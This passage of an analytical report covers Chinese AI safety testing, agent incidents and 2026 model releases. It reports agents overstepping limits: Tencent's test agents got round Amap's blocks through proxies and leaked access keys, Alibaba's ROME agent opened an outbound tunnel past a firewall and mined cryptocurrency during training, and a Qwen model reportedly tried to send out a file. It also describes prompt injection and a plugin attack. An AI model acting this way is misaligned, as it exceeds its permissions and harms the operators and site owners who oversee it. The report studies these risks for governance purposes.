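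Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was not. One possible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse a list of dangerous requests more reliably than they can train it to be honest about what it is doing. Another is that a harmful answer embarrasses the developer publicly as soon as a journalist gets one, whereas a customer may never notice that a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

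In its next update, on 12 August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could be due to new tests or a new way of combining the scores, since Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July. Rapid progress in capability could account for much of the rest. If so, the rise is consistent with the better misuse safeguards that Concordia AI had found in the spring, because safeguards can improve without keeping up with capability.

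### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses fixed thresholds to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, which rankings cannot show. In the framework it developed with Concordia AI, a yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model falls between the lines, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses it. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

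The Chinese companies left red lines like these out of their 2024 pledge. The laboratory set these ones itself, so Alibaba and ByteDance have not promised to follow them.

In July 2025 the laboratory assessed recent leading models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, self-replication, models secretly working together, and AI that carries out AI research without control. It found that no model had crossed a red line, which would have required stopping it, but that some were in the yellow zone and needed more safeguards than an ordinary release would have.

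In February 2026 the laboratory added 17 more complex hacking scenarios to PACEbench. It also found that newer reasoning models were considerably better at persuading and manipulating people than earlier ones, and that contaminating just 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. This matters to companies in a hurry because a dataset could pass the registration rule's checks and still cause the problem. The rule requires companies to check a sample of 4,000 items by hand and allows up to 4% of the sample to be unacceptable. The checks cover illegal content, not the sort of material that teaches dishonesty.

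The laboratory and Concordia AI share a framework, so the laboratory's findings do not independently confirm Concordia AI's. Both organisations may have missed a risk that the framework leaves out.

### Why the rankings differ

Language explains some of the disagreement, because a model that scores well in one language can be much less safe in another. Doubao tied for first place on the Chinese benchmark Flames but came fourth of five on StrongREJECT, which is in English. A Chinese company has reason to spend more effort on the language of its users and its regulator. Models from outside China can have the same problem. Ma and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast was safe against one method of attack 97% of the time in English but only 3% of the time in Chinese.

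The tests also differ in how they treat a model's capability. A weak model that offers a useless plan for a cyberattack may fail a simple refusal test because it didn't refuse, but it would score as low-risk on Concordia AI's index. CAICT's approach falls between the two, since it counts whether the attack code works. Tencent's Hunyuan could therefore have become riskier from one version to the next just because its capability in biology increased, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

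*aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models on safety, security and privacy, includes five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. On one group of ten tests, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 65.1 and the 122-billion-parameter version averaged 69.2, while Google's Gemini 3 averaged 77.2. The gap between the larger Qwen model and Gemini was about twice the gap between the two Qwen models. This suggests that a company's training methods affect safety more than model size does.

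The results also depend on how the testers accessed the models. CAICT tested open-weight models. Ma and colleagues reached Seedream through its programming interface, and they warn that their study did not cover the safeguards a platform adds to its own services. The Doubao app may therefore protect users more than the test scores suggest, and an altered copy of Qwen may protect them less. Hosted models can also change without notice, so a result from January may no longer have been true in March.

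The largest differences come from how each group defines safety. CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that Chinese tests concentrate on domestic law and values, while foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent. CAICT gives loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considers the danger very severe but unlikely in the near future. Concordia AI makes loss of control one of its four areas, so the two groups could reach different verdicts on the same model without either being wrong.

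Companies can take advantage of this by choosing which scores to publicize. Alibaba could truthfully advertise that Qwen3-VL came second of five for following foreign rules, and a competitor could reply, also truthfully, that it resisted every disguise for fewer than one request in 100. Customers who saw only one of these scores would misjudge the model. Competition would reward safer models more reliably if buyers asked every supplier for the same few tests.

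### Whether the companies acted on the results

There is no public sign that a platform company delayed, repaired or withdrew a model because of any of these tests. That is weak evidence that none did, since a company would rarely announce that an outsider had found a dangerous fault in its product. The decline in Qwen's risk indices is consistent with either unannounced repairs made in response to the tests or improvements that Alibaba had already planned.

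The timing made the companies less likely to respond. CAICT tested its 15 models in July 2025 but didn't publish the full results until 24 November, when the models had been available to download for at least four months. Withdrawing the two high-risk models would not have removed existing copies, so the companies' best option was to improve the next version. Tencent and Alibaba added protections against cyberattacks a year later, with Hy4 and Qwen4-Max, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had given them a more obvious reason to do so.

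The clearest recent changes came from start-ups. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release makes some users wait while the developer watches how others use the model. In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed the help its Kimi model gives with cyberattacks. Neither company is known to have acted because of an outside test.

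The law also gives outside testers little influence. ChinAI cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law. According to the interview, China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly. A company that receives a bad result from Fudan or Concordia AI can therefore ignore it and launch as planned.

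The January 2026 version of the report by Ma and colleagues included Doubao 1.8, but a later version leaves it out. A caption in the later version still refers to seven models, although the abstract lists six. The team may have found a mistake in its tests, or ByteDance may have objected. Until one of them explains the omission, Doubao's low scores deserve more caution than the others in the report.

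## Agents that act on phones, computers and the internet

Most of those tests evaluated what a model writes. An agent can also send a message, spend money or delete a file, so a model that answers questions safely may still do harm once someone connects it to tools. When CAICT tested agents on phones and other devices in early 2026, the agents seldom produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to AI Safety in China. The registration test would probably miss that weakness, because it scores only a model's answers to questions.

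### ByteDance's phone assistant

ByteDance launched the Doubao phone assistant on 1 December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and the two companies offered it only to developers and people in the industry. The newsletter writer jeffxiong reports in *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal* that the first 30,000 sold out within a day and that resellers were soon asking 7,999 yuan. Some phones therefore probably reached the general public.

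A user gives the assistant a task, such as finding the lowest price for a kettle. The assistant reads the screen, the Doubao model works out the next step, and the software simulates a tap. It then reads the new screen and continues. In ByteDance's demonstration video, the assistant compared prices in several shopping apps and made restaurant bookings. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists Alibaba's Taobao, JD.com and the travel service Trip.com among the apps the assistant could operate.

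ByteDance's assistant simulated taps in other companies' apps using a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally keep for their own system software. In *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, Lv, Li and Zheng quote a technician who said this made the assistant essentially part of the operating system. ByteDance's Doubao team replied that users had to authorise the assistant first, that it would not make payments or pass identity checks for them, and that ByteDance would not store their screen contents in the cloud for training.

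ByteDance wanted to put the assistant on other manufacturers' phones and did not plan to make its own, according to Caixin's *ByteDance in talks with smartphone makers to embed AI assistant* (2025). Most manufacturers refused to give it such deep access.

#### How other apps responded

WeChat began logging out some users of the Doubao AI phone on the evening of 2 December, citing an abnormal login environment. The apps of two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told users to turn off the phone's assistant before continuing. By 6 December several Alibaba apps, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, were reportedly refusing logins too, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). The payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings also restricted the phone.

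ByteDance quickly gave in and stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, and on 5 December it announced wider limits. The assistant would temporarily stop operating banking and payment apps as a precaution to protect users' money, according to a PANews report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2025). ByteDance also restricted the assistant's use in games and for collecting app rewards. In the same statement, it called for protecting people's right to use AI, China Daily (2025) reported.

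Chinese media claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives about its Doubao AI phone. A source familiar with the matter denied this, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). If the denial is true, ByteDance limited its product within four days under pressure from other companies, without a state order.

### Security reasons and commercial reasons

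App owners have good security reasons to object to simulated taps, because malicious software uses them too and a bank's app cannot easily tell an assistant from a thief's program. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the warnings and logouts to security controls that reacted to the assistant's imitation of a person. WeChat gave a similar explanation and said it had taken no specific action against the phone. The assistant also raises a privacy problem that the user's permission does not solve, because the friends whose messages appear on a WeChat screen have not agreed to let ByteDance's software read them.

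On the day the phone went on sale, an industry committee on cloud computing standards published guidelines saying that agents must not simulate an app's user to get past the app's checks. Dual authorisation, in which both the user and the app agree, would be better, but Lv and colleagues noted that it would take time to set up.

The companies also had money at stake. Apps earn money from their users' attention, and when an assistant compares prices for a user, the user does not see the apps' advertisements. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, told Lv and colleagues that internet companies regard data as their lifeline and do not want outside apps to gain such powerful permissions. Lawfare likewise describes the dispute as a struggle between ByteDance and Tencent over user traffic and data.

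Tencent has defended WeChat in this way before. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on users' WeChat conversations. In 2020 it blocked links from Alibaba's and ByteDance's office apps, according to the AI-generated summary of Caixin's article.

The banks offer the best evidence that the security concern was real, because Agricultural Bank of China does not compete with ByteDance for shoppers or advertisers. Alibaba's motives look more commercial. It connected its own Qwen app to its shopping services less than six weeks after Taobao reportedly began refusing logins, so it did not object in principle to AI that orders goods. However, Alibaba could build its own checks into that connection, whereas it had no control over ByteDance's software. Tencent probably had both security and commercial reasons for its block.

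#### The second version

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026. It can answer questions about what is on the screen and search the phone's photos, messages and notes, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). Its ability to operate other apps, which caused the trouble, is available only as a beta, or trial version. Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* reports that ByteDance emphasized stability more this time.

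Hsiao (2026) reported in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* that ByteDance now asks apps for permission before its phone agent operates them, but that many still refuse. On 14 October, after a 30-day public consultation on its automation rules, ByteDance published a list of 151 apps that had refused. Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) names WeChat, Taobao and Alipay among them, as well as the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi.

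The two chatbots don't hold users' money, so fraud is a weak explanation for refusing automated programs. Their developers may simply want to keep such programs off a free service. Asking permission deals with much of the security problem, but it also gives every competitor a veto. WeChat can now refuse without having to show that automation would endanger anyone.

### OpenClaw and the official warnings

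OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their files, browsers and online accounts, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. People who found it hard to install could run it on a rented cloud server or choose a simpler desktop agent, such as Alibaba's QoderWork or Tencent's WorkBuddy, both of which opened to everyone in early March.

The first official warning came before either launch. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March, a week or so after the launches, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, CNCERT, described the dangers in more detail:

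- A web page can contain hidden instructions that make the agent leak its user's data. This method is called prompt injection.
- The agent can misunderstand what the user wants, and might for example delete the wrong files.
- Plugins, which give the agent new functions, can contain malicious code.
- Attackers can use known flaws in OpenClaw itself.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the agent receives both the user's instructions and the content of a web page as text. Even a high rate of resistance may not be enough. If an agent ignores 99% of hidden instructions and encounters one a day, the chance that at least one works within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

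Plugins can pose a greater risk. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes an experiment called SkillJect. Researchers hid harmful code in a plugin's helper files and wrote innocent-looking instructions that led the agent to run it. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for a cruder version.

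Neither problem is specific to OpenClaw, so the warnings were also relevant to QoderWork and WorkBuddy. Tencent's staff trial of WorkBuddy was a good way to find usability problems such as confusing menus, but employees doing office work are unlikely to attack the program as a criminal would.

A week after CNCERT's warning, the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after OpenClaw's lobster mascot. The guide warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Its title soon passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, so it probably reached more ordinary users than most official documents on AI safety.

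#### From warnings to guidance

CNCERT followed its warning with separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal, including how to choose a cloud service for it. The AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the December 2024 pledge, concentrated on the cloud providers. It collected examples of good practice from them and ran security tests.

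Starting with cloud companies makes sense because they can give thousands of customers a safer configuration at once, install updates, and limit which sites an agent can reach. Nobody can do that for a person who has set up OpenClaw on a laptop at home. But a cloud company earns money when its customers' agents are busy, so it has some reason to keep the limits loose.

TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, and the vice-chairs include officials from CNCERT and CAICT. The committee later published a 90-page report that lists 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. At the rate of one major version every two months, Tencent would release six to twelve new models in that time.

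### The commitments of February 2026

In early February, a month before Alibaba launched QoderWork and Tencent launched WorkBuddy, 13 Chinese companies signed a set of agent safety commitments. AI Safety in China describes the commitments as part of the AI Industry Alliance's work, but doesn't name the companies or give the terms. It is therefore unclear from the newsletter whether Alibaba or Tencent had made any commitments that applied to these products.

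A cloud company that signed could still argue that its promise about its own agents does not apply when it rents out a server for OpenClaw, which other people wrote. The alliance's later tests of cloud providers suggest that it did not think the signatures were enough. The mandatory national standard for agents would close this gap if it covered hosting as well as development, but China was still drafting it in the autumn.

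### Tencent's agents and Alibaba's maps

On 16 October 2026 Tencent acknowledged that agents it was using to evaluate other developers' models had browsed the web in ways the company had not intended. The Swarmchasers, a loose group of outside researchers who met at an AI hackathon, had noticed first, publishing preliminary findings on 4 October and a full report ten days later.

The agents had been doing routine tasks, such as finding out which entrance of Chengdu Zoo most people choose when they navigate with Amap, Alibaba's map service. Because Amap blocks automated requests, the agents tried to get the answer by opening pages through public web tools, sending requests through other websites and using access keys they found in published code.

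The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the researchers recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. Most failed or returned a login screen or an empty page. A few worked, mostly because another service had kept an old copy of the page. One exposed key returned real data from Amap, but the researchers could not tell whose account paid for it. They found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main defences.

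#### Who ran the agents

At first the link to Tencent was uncertain. The traffic came from Tencent Cloud in Hong Kong and passed through a server called "hysandbox-ats", which resembles the name of Tencent's Hy models. But anyone can rent Tencent's servers, and whoever sets up a server can name it anything, as Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) pointed out.

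After noticing that an agent seemed to have read their report, the researchers added text to the page that people could not see, with questions about the reader's model, task and operator. Several agents replied that they were Anthropic's Claude. The researchers thought this unlikely after analysing the agents' writing, so an agent's description of itself is poor evidence of who made it. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports their suggestion that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those used in Anthropic's programming tool, which include the name Claude.

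Tencent's statement established who was running the agents. The company said the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models, but it did not say which models the agents used.

#### Tencent's explanation

Tencent said its review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The researchers had not seen the agents cooperate either, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did. Tencent promised to strengthen its controls on network access and its monitoring of agents.

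The denial about Hunyuan matters less than it may seem, because Tencent chose the tasks, connected the agents to the internet and was responsible for watching them. If another company's model behaved badly, that company's training is also partly to blame. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026) makes a related criticism. If a test asks for information that only Amap displays, and the agent has no legitimate way past Amap's defences, then getting round them is almost the only way to answer correctly. Such a test could encourage an attack on Alibaba even if nobody at Tencent wanted one.

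Tencent was also slow to notice or to act. The agents had been running for nearly a week before the researchers found them, and they continued for four days after the preliminary findings appeared. Tencent has not explained why. Companies constantly test competitors' models so they can claim better scores at the next launch, and an engineer running thousands of these tests may look only at the totals and never read what an individual agent did.

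Accounts differ on how serious the incident was. NDTV reports that the agents stayed inside their sandbox and that the researchers found no access to private systems. TechRadar argues that using a stranger's browser to reach a blocked site is what people mean by escaping a sandbox. TechRadar's view seems closer to the purpose of a sandbox, which is to limit what an agent can affect, wherever its program runs. But the consequences were small, because the agents were looking for information on the popularity of zoo entrances and mostly did not get it.

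ByteDance set up an Alignment & Preparedness team in the same week and began recruiting ten researchers for it. It announced the team in an internal email the day before the full report on Tencent's agents came out, and the email referred to a wider series of agent escapes, so the Amap case was probably not why ByteDance set up the team.

### What happened when an Alibaba team trained ROME

A team using Alibaba's systems had published an account of a more serious incident ten months before Tencent's statement, although The Indian Express described the statement as apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged one. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes how they trained ROME, an agent for programming and similar work built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The code for the sandbox they used is in Alibaba's account on the software site GitHub, according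 to the reference list of *Orchard* (2026), a paper on a similar system.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code.

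The agent tried to reach other parts of the internal network. In one case it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It also used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

Wang and colleagues call these actions side effects of reinforcement learning. This plausibly explains the network connections, since wider access could help an agent finish a programming task and score higher. It explains the mining less well, because mining uses up computing power and does not obviously improve a score.

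The team responded by producing new training data. It added temptations to ordinary tasks, such as a protected system file that the agent could alter to finish sooner, and produced example solutions that avoided them. This teaches the agent to behave better but does not guarantee that it will, so the firewall is still necessary. This account was available to Tencent before it gave its own test agents access to the internet.

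### The order of events

| Case | Release or start | First warning or harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Open release, December 2025 | During training, before release | Safety training data, before release |
| Doubao phone assistant | 1 December 2025 | Logouts from 2 December | Limits from ByteDance by 5 December |
| OpenClaw and the platforms' desktop agents | QoderWork 3 March, WorkBuddy 9 March 2026 | Ministry warning on 5 February, CNCERT in mid-March | Draft guide from TC260 in the spring |
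| Tencent's test agents | 28 September 2026 or earlier | Preliminary findings on 4 October | Activity ended by 8 October; new controls promised on 16 October |

Only the ROME team found the problem and changed the training before releasing its agent. It had an unusually strong reason to look, since the agent was using the team's own expensive chips and setting off Alibaba's alarms. Companies objected to the Doubao phone within a day because they had something to lose and could block it themselves. People who installed OpenClaw had less of this kind of protection, because they bore most of the risk themselves and the companies selling them servers and agents had no commercial reason to turn them away.

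The desktop agents are the clearest example of companies launching a product after a warning. Alibaba and Tencent could reasonably say that the ministry had criticised particular versions of someone else's program. But a company worried mainly about safety might have waited for the fuller advice, which came within two weeks. Tencent would have found even that short delay harder to accept because its closest rival's agent was already open to everyone.

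The Amap incident did not visibly delay Tencent's next flagship model either. The company released Hy4 on 4 November, 19 days after its statement, as Sunil and Baptista reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Filtering Hy4's training data to limit cybersecurity material may make the model less useful to a hacker, but Tencent still has to control what its test agents can access.

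## Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max twelve days later. Both companies announced that they had removed hacking material from the training data and tested the finished model for dangerous abilities, which Chinese platform companies had rarely done with a flagship. Anyone can download Hy4's weights, but Qwen4-Max runs only on Alibaba's servers.

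### Hy4, from preview to system card

Tencent had already published the weights of a preview on 28 August. The preview has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Tencent (2026). The model card, *Hy4 Preview*, warns that the model spent too long on complex tasks and checked its own work too often. "We would rather ship early and hear what breaks", the developers explained. These faults only waste time and money, but if users had found a dangerous one, Tencent could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

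Tencent released the final version on 4 November through its cloud and its own apps. It had trained the model further and added the ability to interpret images and to operate a computer through typed commands or the graphical interface. This time the company held back the weights. It planned to publish them with a system card containing a fuller safety evaluation, as IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布* reported. Sunil and Baptista quote Tencent as promising "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release".

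Tencent released Hy4's weights and system card on 20 November. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) confirms the date for the weights. The card gives results for cybersecurity, biological safety and other areas, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Tencent said that two of its own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, had audited the model and found no obvious risk from offensive abilities. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially.

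Tencent's cloud customers used Hy4 for 16 days before they could read the safety results, while people who downloaded the model could read them from the first day. The 16-day delay was shorter than the median of 42 days that SemiAnalysis found for late results from Chinese developers.

The 16-day gap may have given Tencent time for more testing, but such gaps are common. In July, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, a day ahead of schedule. Tencent also had to prepare Hy4 for the open-source programs used to run models. Other companies could not run Hy4 on their own servers during the gap. Tencent released the weights of the smaller Hy4 flash first, on 18 November, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 flash 模型官宣开源*.

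The August preview may weaken Tencent's precautions. It is the same size as the final model and has an equally permissive licence, but it is unclear whether Tencent filtered its training data in the same way. If not, someone who wanted help with hacking could use the preview instead and lose only ten weeks of improvements.

### Alibaba's return to a closed flagship

Alibaba had kept Qwen 3 Max closed. The company had been divided internally over open weights since at least January 2026, when Chinese media reported that the technical team wanted to release all the weights and management cared more about selling access. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

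The technical team's position won in August, at least for a while. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised to publish its weights the following week, Zhang reported in Global Times. Two weeks later, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Alibaba had returned to releasing the weights of its "Max" models. It was also asking outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot had done. This was a compromise between the two sides of the January dispute, because Alibaba could attract developers and still earn something when they used another company's servers.

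The compromise lasted for one flagship model. On 16 November, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed and promised smaller open models from the same series, but did not say when it would release them.

Alibaba charges customers abroad 25% less for Qwen4-Max than it did for Qwen3.8-Max, even though it released the new model without open weights. The price fell from $2 to $1.50 per million input tokens and from $6 to $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The number of parameters the model uses for each token also fell by about 25%, from 95 billion to 71 billion, so Alibaba seems to have passed on the saving in computing costs. It can still gain from the closed release, because everyone who wants Qwen4-Max has to buy it from Alibaba.

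The closed release does little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading if rivals publish equally capable models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands, Alibaba's own charts showed scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. The benchmark does not measure hacking, but hackers do much of their work at the command line. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November.

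| | Tencent's Hy4 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (used per token) | 770 billion (49 billion) | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) |
| Weights | Published 20 November | Closed, smaller open models promised |
| Cybersecurity data kept | Fixing flaws, writing proofs of concept | Finding and fixing flaws |
| Cybersecurity data removed | Exploits, reverse engineering, penetration testing | Material on offensive attacks |
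| Biology and chemistry | Tested for help with harmful biological experiments | Safety data and extra training against weapons misuse |
| Company's own conclusion | No obvious offensive cyber risk, no meaningful help with harmful biology | No evidence of significant high-risk capabilities |

### How a company filters its data

A company first has to decide what counts as offensive. Tencent filtered by subject, excluding topics such as reverse engineering, or taking a finished program apart to see how it works. Alibaba filtered by the intent of each task, according to Singh. That approach could keep an exercise on repairing a faulty program but remove one on breaking into the same program.

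The company then has to find the material. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers usually rely on keyword searches and classifiers. But the material is rare, so most of the documents a classifier flags may be harmless. Suppose one document in 10,000 is offensive, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless documents. In a billion documents, it would find 95,000 of the 100,000 offensive ones, but it would also flag about 10 million harmless ones, many of them presumably ordinary pages about programming or security. A slower second check on the flagged documents could clear most of the harmless ones, but it would need more computing power.

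Filtering the pre-training text is not enough, because a model can learn hacking later in training. Moonshot found that security material had entered its mid-training data, the smaller, more selective text used between pre-training and post-training. Its reinforcement learning tasks also included vulnerability research, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A model that earns points for breaking into a practice computer can learn to do it by trial and error, even if it has read little on the subject. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages.

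The best way to test whether filtering worked is to compare the model with a second version trained without it. Moonshot made a similar comparison. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded at about four in five tasks and did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

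Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a modest goal, because the most capable closed models set that frontier. K3.1 Pro could meet this goal even if it were the best hacking model that anyone can download. Outsiders also could not check the scores when Moonshot announced them, and the weights were still unavailable two days later, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

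### Why attack and defence are hard to separate

Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character user name but never checks the name's length. A defender and an attacker would both notice the missing check and show that a much longer name crashes the program. The defender then repairs the program, while the attacker works out how to make it run his own commands.

Tencent kept material on proofs of concept, which defenders use to demonstrate that a reported flaw is real. This is reasonable, because a programmer needs that evidence before spending a day on a fix. But it also means that Hy4 was trained on most of what an attacker does in the example. Some proofs of concept also do more than cause a crash, and these are hard to distinguish from exploits.

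The filter probably also makes Hy4 less useful for defensive security work. Defenders use reverse engineering to work out what malicious software does, and a hospital may pay penetration testers to break into its network before a criminal does.

Alibaba also added security checks to the tests it uses when training the model to write software. Besides checking whether a program works, the tests now look for weaknesses such as missing limits on who can open a file, so a program that runs correctly but lets strangers read a customer database could fail. This protects people who use code written by Qwen4-Max, and may prevent more harm than the filter does, since far more people ask a model to write software than to attack it.

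General programming skill limits the effect of filtering more than anything else. Moonshot deliberately preserved this skill in its model, and the model's 81% score suggests that a model that programs well can work out much of what the removed material would have taught. A company could lower the score further by making its model worse at programming, but customers would notice immediately.

### What users could restore

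Someone who downloads Hy4 can train it further on the missing material. Plenty of it is public, since security researchers publish exploits and manuals for teaching. The main obstacle is equipment. At two bytes per parameter, Hy4's weights alone take up 1.54 terabytes, and training needs considerably more memory. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent enough servers, but a gaming computer would not be enough. Hy4 flash, with 224 billion parameters, takes up less than a third of the space.

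A user may not need to train the model. Hy4 accepts a million tokens in one request, roughly 700,000 English words, so a user could paste in several manuals on exploits and ask the model to apply them. The model would probably use them less fluently than knowledge learned in training, but pasting them in takes minutes and costs far less than training.

Refusals are easier still to remove, as security experts told the South China Morning Post, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*.

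An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security. Webster argues that an attacker also needs the expertise to find and exploit flaws. Both arguments are stronger for amateurs than for organised criminals, who may already have the money and skill. They also apply less to small models, which Alibaba has promised to release next. If Alibaba trains the small Qwen4 models on the same filtered data, they will keep the effect of the filtering, but users could train away any refusals Alibaba adds.

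### Biology, chemistry and the internal tests

Tencent says Hy4 knows a good deal of biology but is worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*. Mainly because of this weakness, the company concluded that Hy4 could not meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier. If that is right, the model is safe in this respect for now. But Tencent is trying to close the gap with the best closed models, so it needs to test this conclusion again with each version.

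Alibaba relied more on training, building special datasets and changing its post-training to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Such protections suit a closed model fairly well, because users cannot retrain it. Disguised requests might still work, as they did about two thirds of the time when Ma and colleagues tested an earlier Qwen model.

All of these conclusions come from the companies themselves. Tencent's testers at Xuanwu and Keen are skilled, but they work for the company whose launch depended on the result. Reuters reported that Alibaba found "no evidence" of significant high-risk capabilities, but the strength of that finding depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit them. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, testers who stop after ten attempts would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while testers who make 30 attempts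 would miss it about 4% of the time.

The tests the companies described publicly also focus on what a person might do with the model. Hy4 can now operate a computer, and Tencent had just discovered agents on its own servers trying to get round Amap's defences. Testing whether Hy4 stays within its instructions when a task is blocked would be at least as relevant as testing its knowledge of biology.

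### Why the companies added safeguards

Companies have to filter data before training on it, so whatever caused the filtering must have happened some time before the launch. This rules out several explanations for the filters, although later events may have affected how prominently the companies advertised them.

**The hacking incidents** are the most plausible cause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, early enough to affect the data for all three models. Moonshot also had a particular reason to act. Webster wrote in mid-August that American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

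Two further incidents came too late to change much of the training. Tencent admitted the Amap problem in mid-October. On 26 October the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandbox test. Cohere sells models to businesses and competes with Alibaba, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Alibaba still had a good reason to emphasise safety three weeks later.

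The incidents do not explain why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max. Alibaba had opened Qwen3.8-Max in August, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when worry about hacking was already high.

Customers abroad may have mattered to both companies. Developers have built more than 100,000 models on Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme uses it. A foreign bank that worries about Chinese software may be more willing to try Hy4 if it can read a safety report. Open weights also reassure such a bank, because it can keep its data on its own computers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, has said the company had to be open to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". By his reasoning, Alibaba lost some foreign trust by keeping Qwen4-Max closed, and safety measures could win back only part of it.

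Possible export controls gave the companies another reason to be careful. From June, the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the talks covered both open and closed models and had not led to a published rule. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

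Scholars had been proposing a tiered system. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels:

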